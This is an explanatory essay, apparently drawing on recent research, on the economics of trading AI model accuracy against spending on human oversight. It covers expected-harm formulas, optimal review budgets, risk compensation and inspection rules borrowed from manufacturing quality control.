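# Complements or substitutes: how organizations trade model quality against oversight spending

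## Model quality and oversight as two ways to prevent harm

An organization that lets an AI system make decisions can limit the harm from wrong ones by running a more accurate model or by paying people to check the model's decisions and correct its mistakes. Both cost money and prevent the same losses, so the organization has to decide how much to spend on each, and decide again whenever a better model comes out. Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of adding more of the other, and complements if it raises that value. Researchers disagree about whether model accuracy and human checking are substitutes or complements.

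The insurer Allianz relies on both model quality and human oversight. In its German pet insurance, software reads the invoice that a customer uploads, and AI models compare details such as the date and the policy number with the policy. If the system is uncertain, the case goes to an employee. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of these claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. In Australia, the company uses seven AI agents (programs that each do one part of the job, such as confirming that there was a storm) to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut, usually worth less than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* states that a person makes every payout decision in this process. Both lines of business consist of small, frequent, simple claims, yet Allianz uses much more human review per claim in Australia.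 Neither account gives the system's error rate or the cost of a review, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement is more cost-effective.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. Both the deliberate monitoring and the ability to intervene matter when counting the costs of oversight. A customer who happens to notice a wrong payout is not providing oversight, because nobody assigned the customer to look. Assigning an employee to watch payments is not much use if the employee has no power to stop them.

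Firms can oversee a system in several ways. The most expensive is usually to have a person approve each output, as with the Australian payouts. A firm can also have someone closely examine a sample, say one decision in twenty. It can let the system decide on its own and have people step in when a case looks doubtful, as with the German pet claims. Or it can audit results in bulk afterwards, as Allianz does in Australia with dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for three of these. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who handles exceptions is "on the loop", and one who reviews aggregate results is "over the loop", which works for large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late.

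Oversight spending, e, is the cost of all such work divided by the number of decisions. A reviewer who costs $10 per examined claim and examines one in twenty adds 50 cents to each decision. A standby team that costs $1,000 a day adds $1 per decision when the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 10 cents when it makes 10,000, so e can fall without any cut to oversight.

Separating oversight from model quality requires a convention. Gaube and colleagues count developers as part of oversight when they watch for a gradual decline in performance and retrain the system. Here, the wages for that monitoring count as oversight spending, e, while the retrained model's lower error rate counts as model quality. Software that checks the model's output without a person also counts as model quality, since it changes how many errors reach the reviewers.

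### The expected-harm formula

A production function, in economics, gives the output that a producer obtains from given amounts of its inputs. For safety the output is harm avoided, and the simplest version starts from the harm that remains:

Expected harm = N · p · (1 − q(e)) · L

N is the volume, the number of decisions the AI system makes in a period. The model error rate p is the share of those decisions that are wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate q(e) is the share of wrong decisions that oversight finds and corrects. It rises with oversight spending e, but by less with each extra dollar. The residual error rate, p(1 − q), is the share of all decisions that are wrong and remain uncorrected. L is the loss from one uncorrected error.

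Recent work often uses this calculation, though the notation varies. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, multiplies a draft's error rate by the chance that a checker misses the error, and uses q for what is p here. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting a machine-read figure immediately with the cost of a review plus the loss from errors that survive it. It also lists complications that the short formula omits, including reviewers of unequal skill, queueing delays, and new errors that reviewers introduce.

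In the case the formula describes, model quality and oversight are substitutes. One more dollar of oversight per decision raises the catch rate by q′(e), the slope of the catch curve at the current level of spending, and so prevents p · q′(e) · L of harm per decision. This marginal value of oversight is proportional to p, so it falls as the model improves. A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs can find about 20 errors if the model is wrong 2% of the time, but only about two in the same hours if it is wrong 0.2% of the time.

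Let accuracy be a = 1 − p and let safety be the negative of expected harm per decision. The cross effect, which is the change in the marginal value of one input when the other increases, is then −q′(e) · L. This is negative as long as more spending catches more errors, so the two inputs are substitutes. If it were positive, they would be complements. The effect is symmetrical, so heavy spending on review also makes a better model worth less to the firm, because its staff would have caught some of the errors that the better model avoids.

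Lijo calls *believed error* and checking time complements, because a worker who expects more errors checks more. This wording can mislead, but it is equivalent to calling believed accuracy and checking time substitutes.

The result holds for fixed stakes, fixed volume and a fixed catch curve. Suppose a firm gets a model with a tenth of the errors and responds by giving it decisions on which a mistake does twenty times as much harm. Then p · L has doubled, and the next dollar of review prevents twice as much harm as before. The catch curve may also shift if the remaining errors are harder for reviewers to see. Hardly anyone disputes the algebra, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether stakes, volume and the catch curve stay fixed when models improve.

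### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question of whether better models reduce oversight can refer to the marginal value of oversight (p · q′(e) · L), spending per decision (e), or the total oversight budget (N · e). These can move in different directions.

A fall in the marginal value of review need not lower spending on it. If an extra dollar of review used to prevent $50 of harm and now prevents $5, the firm still has good reason to spend more. Spending can also change abruptly when marginal value changes gradually. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system and check the result, or pass it on unchecked. Very small differences in the worker's ability can change which option is best. Lijo saw something similar in an experiment in which an AI reviewer was told the true error rate of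 the AI that had drafted a business brief. As that rate rose, the reviewer switched abruptly from not checking to checking, near the point where checking became worth its cost. The reviewer was a model whose instructions stated the costs, so the result illustrates the logic but is weak evidence about human staff.

The total oversight budget also depends on volume. Suppose a firm reviews 100,000 claims a year at $4 each, for $400,000. It then adopts a better model, cuts review to $1 per claim, and extends the system to a million claims, which raises its oversight budget to $1 million. Someone who counted the firm's reviewers might conclude that better AI and human checking go together, even though each claim gets a quarter of the attention it used to get.

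### A running example

In a hypothetical firm, each uncaught error causes a $10,000 loss, which the firm bears in full. Its catch rate is q(e) = 1 − exp(−e/2), where e is review spending in dollars per decision and exp is the exponential function. Spending $2 per decision catches 63% of the model's errors, $4 catches 86% and $6 catches 95%. The firm uses three successive models, with error rates of 2%, 0.2% and 0.02%.

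| Model error rate | Expected loss per decision, no review | Expected loss per decision, $2 of review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $73.58 |
| 0.2% | $20 | $7.36 |
| 0.02% | $2 | $0.74 |

The last column does not include the $2 spent on review. The top two rows show substitution, since that $2 prevents about $126 of loss per decision with the 2% model and about $13 with the 0.2% model. Similarly, moving from the 2% model to the 0.2% model is worth $180 per decision without review and $66 with $2 of review. Working out how much the firm should spend on review under each model requires a further calculation that weighs these losses against the cost of the review.

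The shape of the catch curve comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If a searcher looks steadily with no clue to where the object is, the chance of not having found it shrinks by the same proportion each minute. Lijo takes the curve from search theory, and Huang and colleagues also use it, with a parameter for the reviewer's skill at spotting errors.

The 63%, however, is an assumption and may be too high. When Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with an AI system's output at hand, the implied chance of detecting an AI error was about 9%. They present this as a demonstration of how to estimate the parameters from data, and one clinician can't show how reviewers perform in general, but the result illustrates that paying for review doesn't guarantee that errors are caught.

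The example also assumes that the firm knows its error rates. Lijo points out that it would have to learn them by auditing. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than some small p, a firm needs roughly 3/p audited outputs without an error. For the 0.02% model, the firm would need about 15,000 clean audits before it could know that it needs less checking, and the result would apply only to the kind of task audited.

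### Risk compensation

In the 1970s, economists argued over a similar problem in car safety. The US government had made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash would drive less carefully, and that this could cancel out the gain in safety. His data appeared to fully support this argument. Total deaths did not fall, because fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed. Economists now call drivers' response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

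The theory of an offsetting response has held up better than Peltzman's estimate of its size. In an interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the effect. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used US data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belted drivers took more risks, mostly showed no clear change, although some versions of the analysis that gave more weight to populous states found an increase. The newer study doesn't retest Peltzman's, because it examined laws requiring people to wear belts and he examined rules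 on how manufacturers built cars, but it does make a complete offset look like a poor default assumption.

The offset is the part of a model's safety improvement that a firm loses by cutting oversight in response. If the firm in the example replaces the 2% model with the 0.2% model and keeps its $2 of review, expected loss per decision falls by $66, from $73.58 to $7.36. If it instead drops review when it switches models, the loss falls only to $20, so the offset is $12.64, about a fifth of the improvement.

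The offset can be larger if the firm starts with more review. With $6 of review, the 2% model leaves an expected loss of about $10 per decision, so switching to the 0.2% model with no review would double that loss. In general, if oversight caught more than 90% of the old model's errors, switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors and removing oversight increases harm.

An offset can be worthwhile. The economist David Henderson, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, notes that faster driving saves time. A firm that spends less on review likewise benefits by saving money. In the case just described, the firm saves $6 per decision but lets through $10 more in losses. It loses on this trade if it bears those losses itself, but profits if its customers bear them, as pedestrians bore losses from drivers' choices in Peltzman's study.

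The comparison with drivers is imperfect because a driver both chooses how carefully to drive and does the driving, whereas in a firm a manager sets the review budget and somebody else does the reviewing. Checking can therefore weaken in more than one way. When the manager cuts the budget, e falls and the catch curve stays where it was, and anyone with access to the payroll can see the cut. When a reviewer's attention fades, the catch rate drops but e stays the same, so the accounts would not show the change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another from an AI agent stop paying close attention to what they approve.

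Some cases fall between the two. The workers in Huang and colleagues' model have no lapse, but they may check less than their employer would like because a missed error harms them less than it harms the institution. A deliberate cut in checking can also be based on a wrong error rate. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate.

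### Three positions

One position, which Lijo develops in most detail, is that better models justify less oversight, because each dollar of checking finds fewer errors and at some error rate a rational firm should stop checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the opposite view, that better models call for more oversight, because AI agents take on longer and more complex tasks and the human capacity to verify their work becomes the bottleneck. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research is described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, hold that oversight stays useful, but that keeping people motivated to look for errors costs more as the errors become rare.

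## The case that better models justify less oversight

Review finds fewer errors as models improve, so people who want to cut it can argue that the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere, even if some of the remaining errors are harmful.

Suppose the hypothetical firm runs two AI systems that make the same number of decisions, one wrong 2% of the time and the other 0.02%, and has $4 to spend on reviewing each pair of decisions. If it spends $2 on each system, its expected loss is about $74 per pair. If it spends all $4 on the less accurate system and leaves the other unchecked, the loss drops to $29. A charity that cared only about preventing harm would also spend the whole $4 on the less accurate system.

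*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses a harder version, in which an organization has many tasks, a fixed budget for human validation, and no advance knowledge of how reliable the AI is on each task. It proposes an algorithm that learns where human checks help most and moves effort there. But the argument for reviewing accurate systems less depends on spending the savings on oversight elsewhere. If a firm keeps them as profit, it cuts its costs without preventing any harm elsewhere.

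Reviewers can also add errors by changing correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose the firm's reviewers catch 90% of errors but spoil one correct decision in 1,000. They cut the 2% model's error rate to about 0.3%, but raise the 0.02% model's to about 0.1%, five times what it would be without them. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A team can do worse than the person alone but better than the AI alone, so this average doesn't show that review usually makes AI systems worse. It is still a good reason to measure what review achieves before paying for it.

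### How much a rational firm spends

A firm that bears its own losses wants the lowest total of review costs and losses from uncaught errors. Per decision, that total is

Total cost = e + p · (1 − q(e)) · L

Another dollar of review is worth paying for as long as it prevents more than a dollar of loss, so the firm raises e until

p · q′(e) · L = 1

If even the first dollar of oversight spending prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb (2002) derived the same condition for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, using the chance that an attack succeeds instead of the model's error rate. Similarly, Huang and colleagues prove that a worker who has handed a task to an AI system does best not to check it at all if their skill at spotting errors is below a certain level.

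In the running example, q′(e) = ½ · exp(−e/2), and solving the condition gives e = 2 · ln(pL/2), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Model error rate | Best review spending per decision | Catch rate | Residual error rate | Review plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9.21 | 99% | 0.02% | $11.21 |
| 0.2% | $4.61 | 90% | 0.02% | $6.61 |
| 0.02% | $0 | 0% | 0.02% | $2.00 |

The model's error rate falls a hundredfold, but the rate of errors that get through review stays at 0.02% because the firm uses the whole improvement to cut spending on review. Safety improves only when the model's own error rate drops below 0.02%, because the firm then has no oversight left to cut. A model with a 0.01% error rate would halve the number of errors that get through.

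This happens because, on the exponential curve, each extra dollar of oversight catches the same share of the remaining errors. The value of the next dollar depends only on how many errors remain, not on how many the model originally made. The firm stops spending when the remaining errors cost it $2 per decision, whichever model it started with.

This is good for a firm that pays for its own errors, because it gets the same safety for $2.00 per decision instead of $11.21. The result can be worse if other people bear part of the loss, because the firm then stops checking too early. It can also be worse if volume grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while its applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

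A fixed budget strengthens the case for cutting oversight. If a dollar spent on another system would prevent $5 of loss, the 1 on the right side of the condition becomes a 5, and the firm should stop checking a model once its error rate falls to 0.1%.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect with no protection. The exponential curve has the same ceiling. In the example, $4.61 is 23% of the $20 expected loss, and $9.21 is less than 5% of $200. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later extended the result to many other curves, and that other researchers found exceptions. As a rough test, a firm that spends $10 on review to avoid $20 of expected loss is probably overspending, unless its catch curve is unusual.

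### How the catch curve changes the result

The complete offset depends on the exponential curve. Huang and colleagues also use an inverse-linear curve, which they describe as an approximation to the exponential that simplifies the algebra. In the running example, it is q(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + e/2). The two curves start with the same slope, so the firm still stops checking at an error rate of 0.02%. As spending rises, the inverse-linear curve flattens much sooner.

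| Model error rate | Best review spending per decision | Catch rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18.00 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | $4.32 | 68% | 0.063% |
| 0.02% | $0 | 0% | 0.02% |

Now each tenfold improvement in the model cuts the residual error rate by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The firm cuts review spending even more sharply than before, from $18.00 to $4.32 per decision, but it still ends up safer. If it had kept spending $18.00 after switching from the 2% model to the 0.2% model, its expected loss from uncaught errors would have dropped from $20 per decision to $2. With the cut, the loss drops to $6.32, so reduced review offsets 24% of the safety gain.

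Many curves lie between these two. One of Gordon and Loeb's families, rewritten as a catch rate, is q(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + αe)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If a firm with this kind of curve always spends the optimal amount on checking, and that amount stays above zero, a tenfold better model cuts its residual error rate by a factor of 10^(1/(β + 1)). The factor is 3.2 when β is 1 and 1.6 when β is 4. As β grows, it approaches 1, which means the reduction in checking offsets nearly all of the model's improvement.

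The difference depends on whether some errors are harder to find than others. If all are equally easy to spot, reviewers find the same share of the remaining errors with each additional dollar, and the curve is exponential. If some are obvious and others obscure, reviewers find the obvious ones first and the share falls. Averaging exponential curves over errors whose detection rates follow an exponential distribution gives exactly the inverse-linear curve. Since real errors surely vary in difficulty, a partial offset seems more likely than a complete one.

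To tell which case it is in, an organization has to know what share of the remaining errors the next dollar of review catches, and whether that share holds steady or falls as spending rises. Its overall catch rate isn't enough, because that rate could be 90% in either situation, after $4.61 of review if the share holds steady or $18.00 if it falls.

One way to find out is to plant 100 known errors in the work and vary how much time reviewers get. Spending $2, $4 and $6 on review per decision would find about 63, 86 and 95 of them on the exponential curve, and 50, 67 and 75 on the inverse-linear curve. Another way is to have several reviewers examine the same outputs in turn, each correcting the errors they find before the next begins. *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling*, by Bonett and Woodward, develops a statistical model that uses such inspections to estimate how many defects a product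 has, including those that every inspector missed. But planted errors may be easier to see than the model's own, and an error that no reviewer could recognize would not appear in any reviewer's count.

### When every check has a fixed cost

So far the firm could buy review in any amount. In practice, a reviewer usually has to open the file and read it before finding anything, so a check has a minimum cost. If that cost is k and the check catches a share q of errors, it is worth doing only if

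p · q · L > k

A $5 check that catches 90% of errors breaks even at an error rate of about 0.056%. With the 0.2% model, the firm checks every decision, and 0.02% of decisions are wrong and uncaught. If it switches to a model with a 0.05% error rate, it stops checking, and 0.05% are wrong and uncaught. Its total cost falls from $7 to $5 per decision, but two and a half times as many errors get through. When the cost of checking is fixed, a better model can leave the public worse off even though the firm has calculated correctly.

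The statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis* gives factories a rule for when to inspect incoming parts, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls the all-or-none rule. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing the final product if a defective part gets into it. If the fraction of defective parts is below k₁/k₂, the factory should inspect none, and if it is above, it should inspect them all. One of Deming's examples was a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were faulty, and replacing one later cost about $30, so each test saved less than a cent in repairs on average.

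Two of the rule's assumptions fit AI systems badly: that the factory tests the final product before it leaves, and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. Under these assumptions, a bad circuit has to be repaired but never reaches a customer. An insurer whose AI system wrongly rejects a claim often has no later test, and may hear of the mistake only if the customer complains.

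Deming's threshold also leaves out the share of errors that a check catches, which can change the decision. In an example from a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and about one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The expected loss was 50 cents per transaction, so under the threshold the bank should have checked everything. But Deming thought a checker might find only half of such errors. In that case, each check would prevent an average of 25 cents of loss, the same amount it cost.

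### Restoring inspection when quality slips

Manufacturers have long had procedures for reducing inspection without eliminating it. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Switching rules adjust the strictness of inspection to the supplier's recent record. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts the rules in a US military standard. After ten consecutive batches without a rejection, the buyer may move from normal to reduced inspection, but must return to normal inspection if a single batch is rejected. If two of five consecutive batches fail, the buyer moves to tightened inspection until five in a row pass.

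The international equivalent works similarly. Under the rules in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a supplier qualifies for reduced inspection with a switching score of at least 30 and loses it after one failed batch. ISO (2013), describing a related standard, says such rules are meant to protect the consumer automatically if quality deteriorates and to offer an incentive to reduce inspection if quality stays good. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, lets the government stop accepting a product until the supplier has removed the causes of the defects. Sampling then restarts at the tightened stage.

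An organization could review an AI system the same way, checking less after a long clean record and returning to more checks immediately after a failure. This partly answers the worry about cutting oversight, because a failure reverses the cut. Review never falls to zero, since the firm needs some inspection to notice that quality has slipped. The formula p · q · L counts only the errors that a check finds and leaves out what the firm learns about the rest.

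But switching rules work more slowly as errors become rarer. Suppose a firm reviews 200 outputs a week from the model with a 0.02% error rate, and that rate jumps to 0.2%. Even if the reviewers miss nothing, the next weekly sample has only a 33% chance of containing an error, and the firm would wait three weeks on average to see one. Until then, at 10,000 decisions a week and $10,000 per error, the jump would cost the firm about $180,000 a week.

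### Where the argument is weakest

Everything above takes p as known, but a firm knows only its error rate on past cases. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argued that a manufacturer can rationally predict tomorrow's quality only if the process is in statistical control, meaning that its results vary randomly around a stable level. He added that manufacturing processes are not naturally in this state and have to be brought into it. An AI system can leave it suddenly, for instance when the developer updates the model or customers start sending a new kind of document.

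Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, applied the all-or-none rule to several manufacturing cases and found that it worked well, but noted that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and that no batches were made while the process was out of control. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several of the cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

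The count of past errors can also fall because reviewers catch fewer of them. Deming knew of a company that lowered its defect count by removing eight of its ten inspectors. Customers later returned defective products and made claims. A firm that estimates its model's error rate from the errors its reviewers report will see the same apparent improvement if the reviewers become less careful, and may cut oversight again as a result.

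Underestimating the error rate costs the firm in the running example more than overestimating it. If the firm believes its model is wrong 0.02% of the time and the truth is 0.2%, it spends nothing on review and loses $20 per decision, about $13.40 more than it had to. If it makes the opposite mistake, it spends $4.61 on review it doesn't need and ends up $2.80 worse off. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy hand over more work than they should, and quality suffers. A little doubt is therefore enough to justify some review. If the firm sees a one in ten chance that the true rate is 0.2% and otherwise trusts the 0.02% figure, it should spend $1.28 per decision on review instead of nothing.

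Deming's advice was even stricter for suppliers whose quality swings unpredictably. He recommended Joyce Orsini's rule, under which a buyer inspects everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection. An error costs the hypothetical firm 2,000 times as much as its $5 check, so the firm would have to check every decision as long as its error rate was unpredictable, however good the past average.

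Clustered errors also pose a problem for the formula, which adds up errors one at a time and so gives the same result whether they are scattered or clustered. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 decisions a week with the 0.02% model, which comes to 100 errors in 50 weeks, and considers running its $5 check on 200 decisions a week. The checks would cost $50,000 over the 50 weeks. If the errors are scattered, the reviewers will catch about two of them and prevent $18,000 of loss, so the review isn't worth it.

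If all 100 errors instead fall in a single week because of a faulty update, that week's sample has an 84% chance of exposing at least one. A full recheck of the week's decisions would then cost $50,000 and prevent about $900,000 of loss, provided the firm can still reverse them. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the sample is worth its cost only when the errors are clustered. All-or-none rules depend on errors being independent, and they can fail when one inspection gives the firm information about other decisions. Gordon and Loeb likewise list correlated risks among the things their model omits.

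The argument is least reliable when the loss has no clear upper limit. Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss is below some very large number, and they exclude catastrophes. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses, which is unrealistic if one error could bankrupt it. Even for ordinary errors, Deming doubted that anyone could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost.

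A rare disaster can justify much more review spending even if its cost is finite. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs $1 billion and the rest cost $10,000 each. The average loss per error is then about $110,000, and the best review spending for the 0.02% model rises from zero to $4.80 per decision, slightly more than the firm spent on the 0.2% model when it knew of no such disaster. The firm is unlikely to discover this from its own records, because at an error rate of 0.02% it would have to make 50 million decisions, on average, to see one such disaster.

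## The case that better models call for more oversight

Firms may give a better model more decisions than they gave the old one, and riskier ones. Oversight spending can then rise even though each decision is less likely to be wrong. The case for cutting review assumes that the new model does the same work as the old one.

In the running example, the best review spending falls from $9.21 per decision with the 2% model to $4.61 with the 0.2% model. Spending per decision halves, so the total oversight budget rises if the number of decisions more than doubles. If the firm also moves to decisions on which an error costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, spending per decision stays at $9.21. The best amount, 2 · ln(pL/2), depends only on the error rate p times the loss per error L, and that product is $200 both for the 2% model on the original decisions and for the 0.2% model on the new ones.

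| Model and work | Decisions per week | Review spending per decision | Weekly oversight budget | Weekly expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% model, $10,000 errors | 10,000 | $9.21 | $92,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.2% model, same work | 10,000 | $4.61 | $46,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.2% model, triple the volume | 30,000 | $4.61 | $138,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.2% model, triple the volume, $100,000 errors | 30,000 | $9.21 | $276,000 | $60,000 |

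If the firm reviews at all, it stops adding review on the exponential curve when the remaining harm falls to $2 per decision, whatever the model or the stakes. Weekly harm is therefore $2 times the number of decisions, so it grows in proportion to volume and a better model does not reduce it.

The inverse-linear curve gives a milder result. The oversight budget rises only if volume more than quadruples, and total harm rises only if volume grows more than 3.2 times. On either curve, the best spending per decision is zero once the error rate falls to 0.02%, so only higher stakes can restore oversight, however much volume grows.

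More total harm isn't always a worse outcome. If employees used to make the extra 20,000 decisions, got 1% of them wrong and had nobody checking, they caused $2 million of harm a week, compared with $40,000 for the AI system. If nobody made those decisions before, the $40,000 is new harm and should be weighed against the value of the decisions.

A better model gives a rational firm a reason to automate more decisions. Review plus expected loss comes to $11.21 per decision with the 2% model and $6.61 with the 0.2% model, so a decision worth $8 to the firm becomes worth automating. Riskier decisions also become cheaper to automate. When an error would cost $100,000, the total falls from $15.82 to $11.21. But the oversight budget rises only if the 41% drop from $11.21 to $6.61 more than doubles the number of automated decisions. That requires demand to grow by roughly 1.3% for each 1% fall in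 cost, or by more if the firm has other costs per decision that don't fall.

### Cheap automation and costly verification

The fullest theory behind this position is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people can.) It compares two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls for every task as computing grows. The cost to verify is

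Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

Verification can take milliseconds, as when a programmer checks whether code compiles, or years, as when an investor waits to learn whether a company was worth backing. More experienced experts can judge sooner, but hiring them makes verification more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed.

A firm automates a task once an AI agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result only if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay to check the task. Suppose the wage for a task is $200 and the verification budget is $80. If automation costs $300 and verification costs $90, a person keeps doing the task. When computing power doubles, the cost of automation falls to $150 and the firm hands the task to an agent. Verification still costs $90, so nobody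 checks the result.

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. With enough computing power, the first share approaches 100%. The second depends on human experience, which may shrink if AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the gap to widen.

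Inside the gap, a firm can leave a task to people or deploy an agent without a check. It chooses the unchecked agent if its own share of the loss would be less than the cost of verification. In this theory, then, verification becomes more valuable to society, but firms have reasons to skip it. The paper recommends much more spending on oversight but predicts that the verified share of AI work will fall if policy doesn't change.

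How much this says about model accuracy depends on the assumptions. The cost to verify doesn't include an error rate, so checking an output costs the same whether the AI is usually right or usually wrong. Errors come in through "alignment", a number between 0 and 1 for how closely agents follow human intent. Harmful output is then

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of agent work

This has the same form as N · p · (1 − q), the number of uncaught errors. Raising alignment lowers the value of verifying another unit of work, so the two are substitutes. The paper's solution confirms this, since the firm's best verification budget falls as alignment improves. The budget rises with the amount of agent work and with the firm's liability.

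The theory assumes that verified machine work and human steering and checking are complements. It combines them through a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which more of one input always makes the other more productive. If the two inputs have equal weight, four times as much machine work doubles the value of an extra hour of human work. The authors explain in a footnote that they chose this form because it is tractable and captures the intuition that the two are complements. But the formula links the value of human checking to the quantity of machine work, so it doesn't show that a more accurate machine makes checking more valuable when the quantity stays the same.

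The paper's treatment of time is also debatable. It counts a task whose outcome takes ten years to appear as ten times as costly to verify as one whose outcome takes a year, even if an expert spends the same afternoon on each, because the verifier remains responsible for the outcome all that time. This definition makes corporate strategy and venture capital almost impossible to verify, although early evidence can reveal some mistakes long before the final outcome. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, goes further, describing human checking time as fixed by biology. In the paper, however, training, simulated practice and better tools can all reduce the cost.

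### When reviewers run out of time

Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* starts from a simpler constraint, which is that reviewers have limited hours. If the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each one takes, exceeds those hours, some outputs go unreviewed or all get less attention. Naito applies this to institutions that must accept whatever the public sends, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

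Naito divides review into identifying the kind of statement, judging whether it is sound, and acting on the judgment, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Greater accuracy tends to lower only the cost of judging. The cost of acting grows with the number of outputs, whether or not they are correct. But some of that work, such as revising a treatment plan after a correct diagnosis, would be necessary even if the AI never made a mistake, so counting it as oversight would overstate how much checking an accurate model needs.

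Naito's example, in which applications triple, the error rate halves and harmful approvals rise by half, leaves out limits on reviewers' time. If the hypothetical firm can't expand its review team beyond the $92,000 a week it spent reviewing the 2% model's decisions, it can spend only $3.07 on each decision at 30,000 decisions a week. With the 0.2% model, reviewers then catch 78% of errors, and the errors they miss cost $129,000 a week, more than six times the original $20,000. Another dollar of review would prevent $2.15 of loss, so the firm would buy more if it could find the reviewers.

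*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar result for work that combines automatic and human checks. If software can check 20% of outputs and people have time for half of the rest, 60% get checked. If the volume doubles, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. If software can check everything, volume doesn't affect the share checked. The result is about how much work gets checked and doesn't imply that AI outputs are less reliable than human ones.

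If the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years, according to *Flow-by-Flow*. Naito would therefore limit how many submissions reach reviewers. The growth rates in this analysis are assumptions, however, and unlike a patent office, a company that chooses how many decisions to automate can limit its expansion to the pace at which it hires reviewers. For this reason, Naito excludes cases such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the hospital controls the caseload and supervision may keep up.

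### Growth in volume is not complementarity

Someone can accept all of this and still think model quality and oversight are substitutes. A machine that reduces the labor needed to build each car can still increase employment at the factory if cheaper cars sell well enough. Economists call two inputs gross complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other after output has adjusted. The same inputs can be substitutes when output is fixed. *Execution and Evaluation* derives its labor-demand result at fixed output and treats the pressure from higher volume separately.

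When volume grows, the firm pays to review more decisions, but the marginal value of review on each decision, p · q′(e) · L, stays the same. Higher stakes raise that marginal value, but they would raise it just as much if the model had stayed the same. Accuracy itself doesn't make checking more productive in either case.

Because accuracy and review are substitutes in production in the example, the firm should halve its spending per decision when it adopts the better model, even as its total budget grows. If it triples its volume with the 0.2% model but keeps spending $9.21 on each decision, it pays an extra $138,000 a week to prevent $54,000 of loss. If accuracy and review were complements, the firm should instead review each decision more closely after adopting the better model, even with no change in its work.

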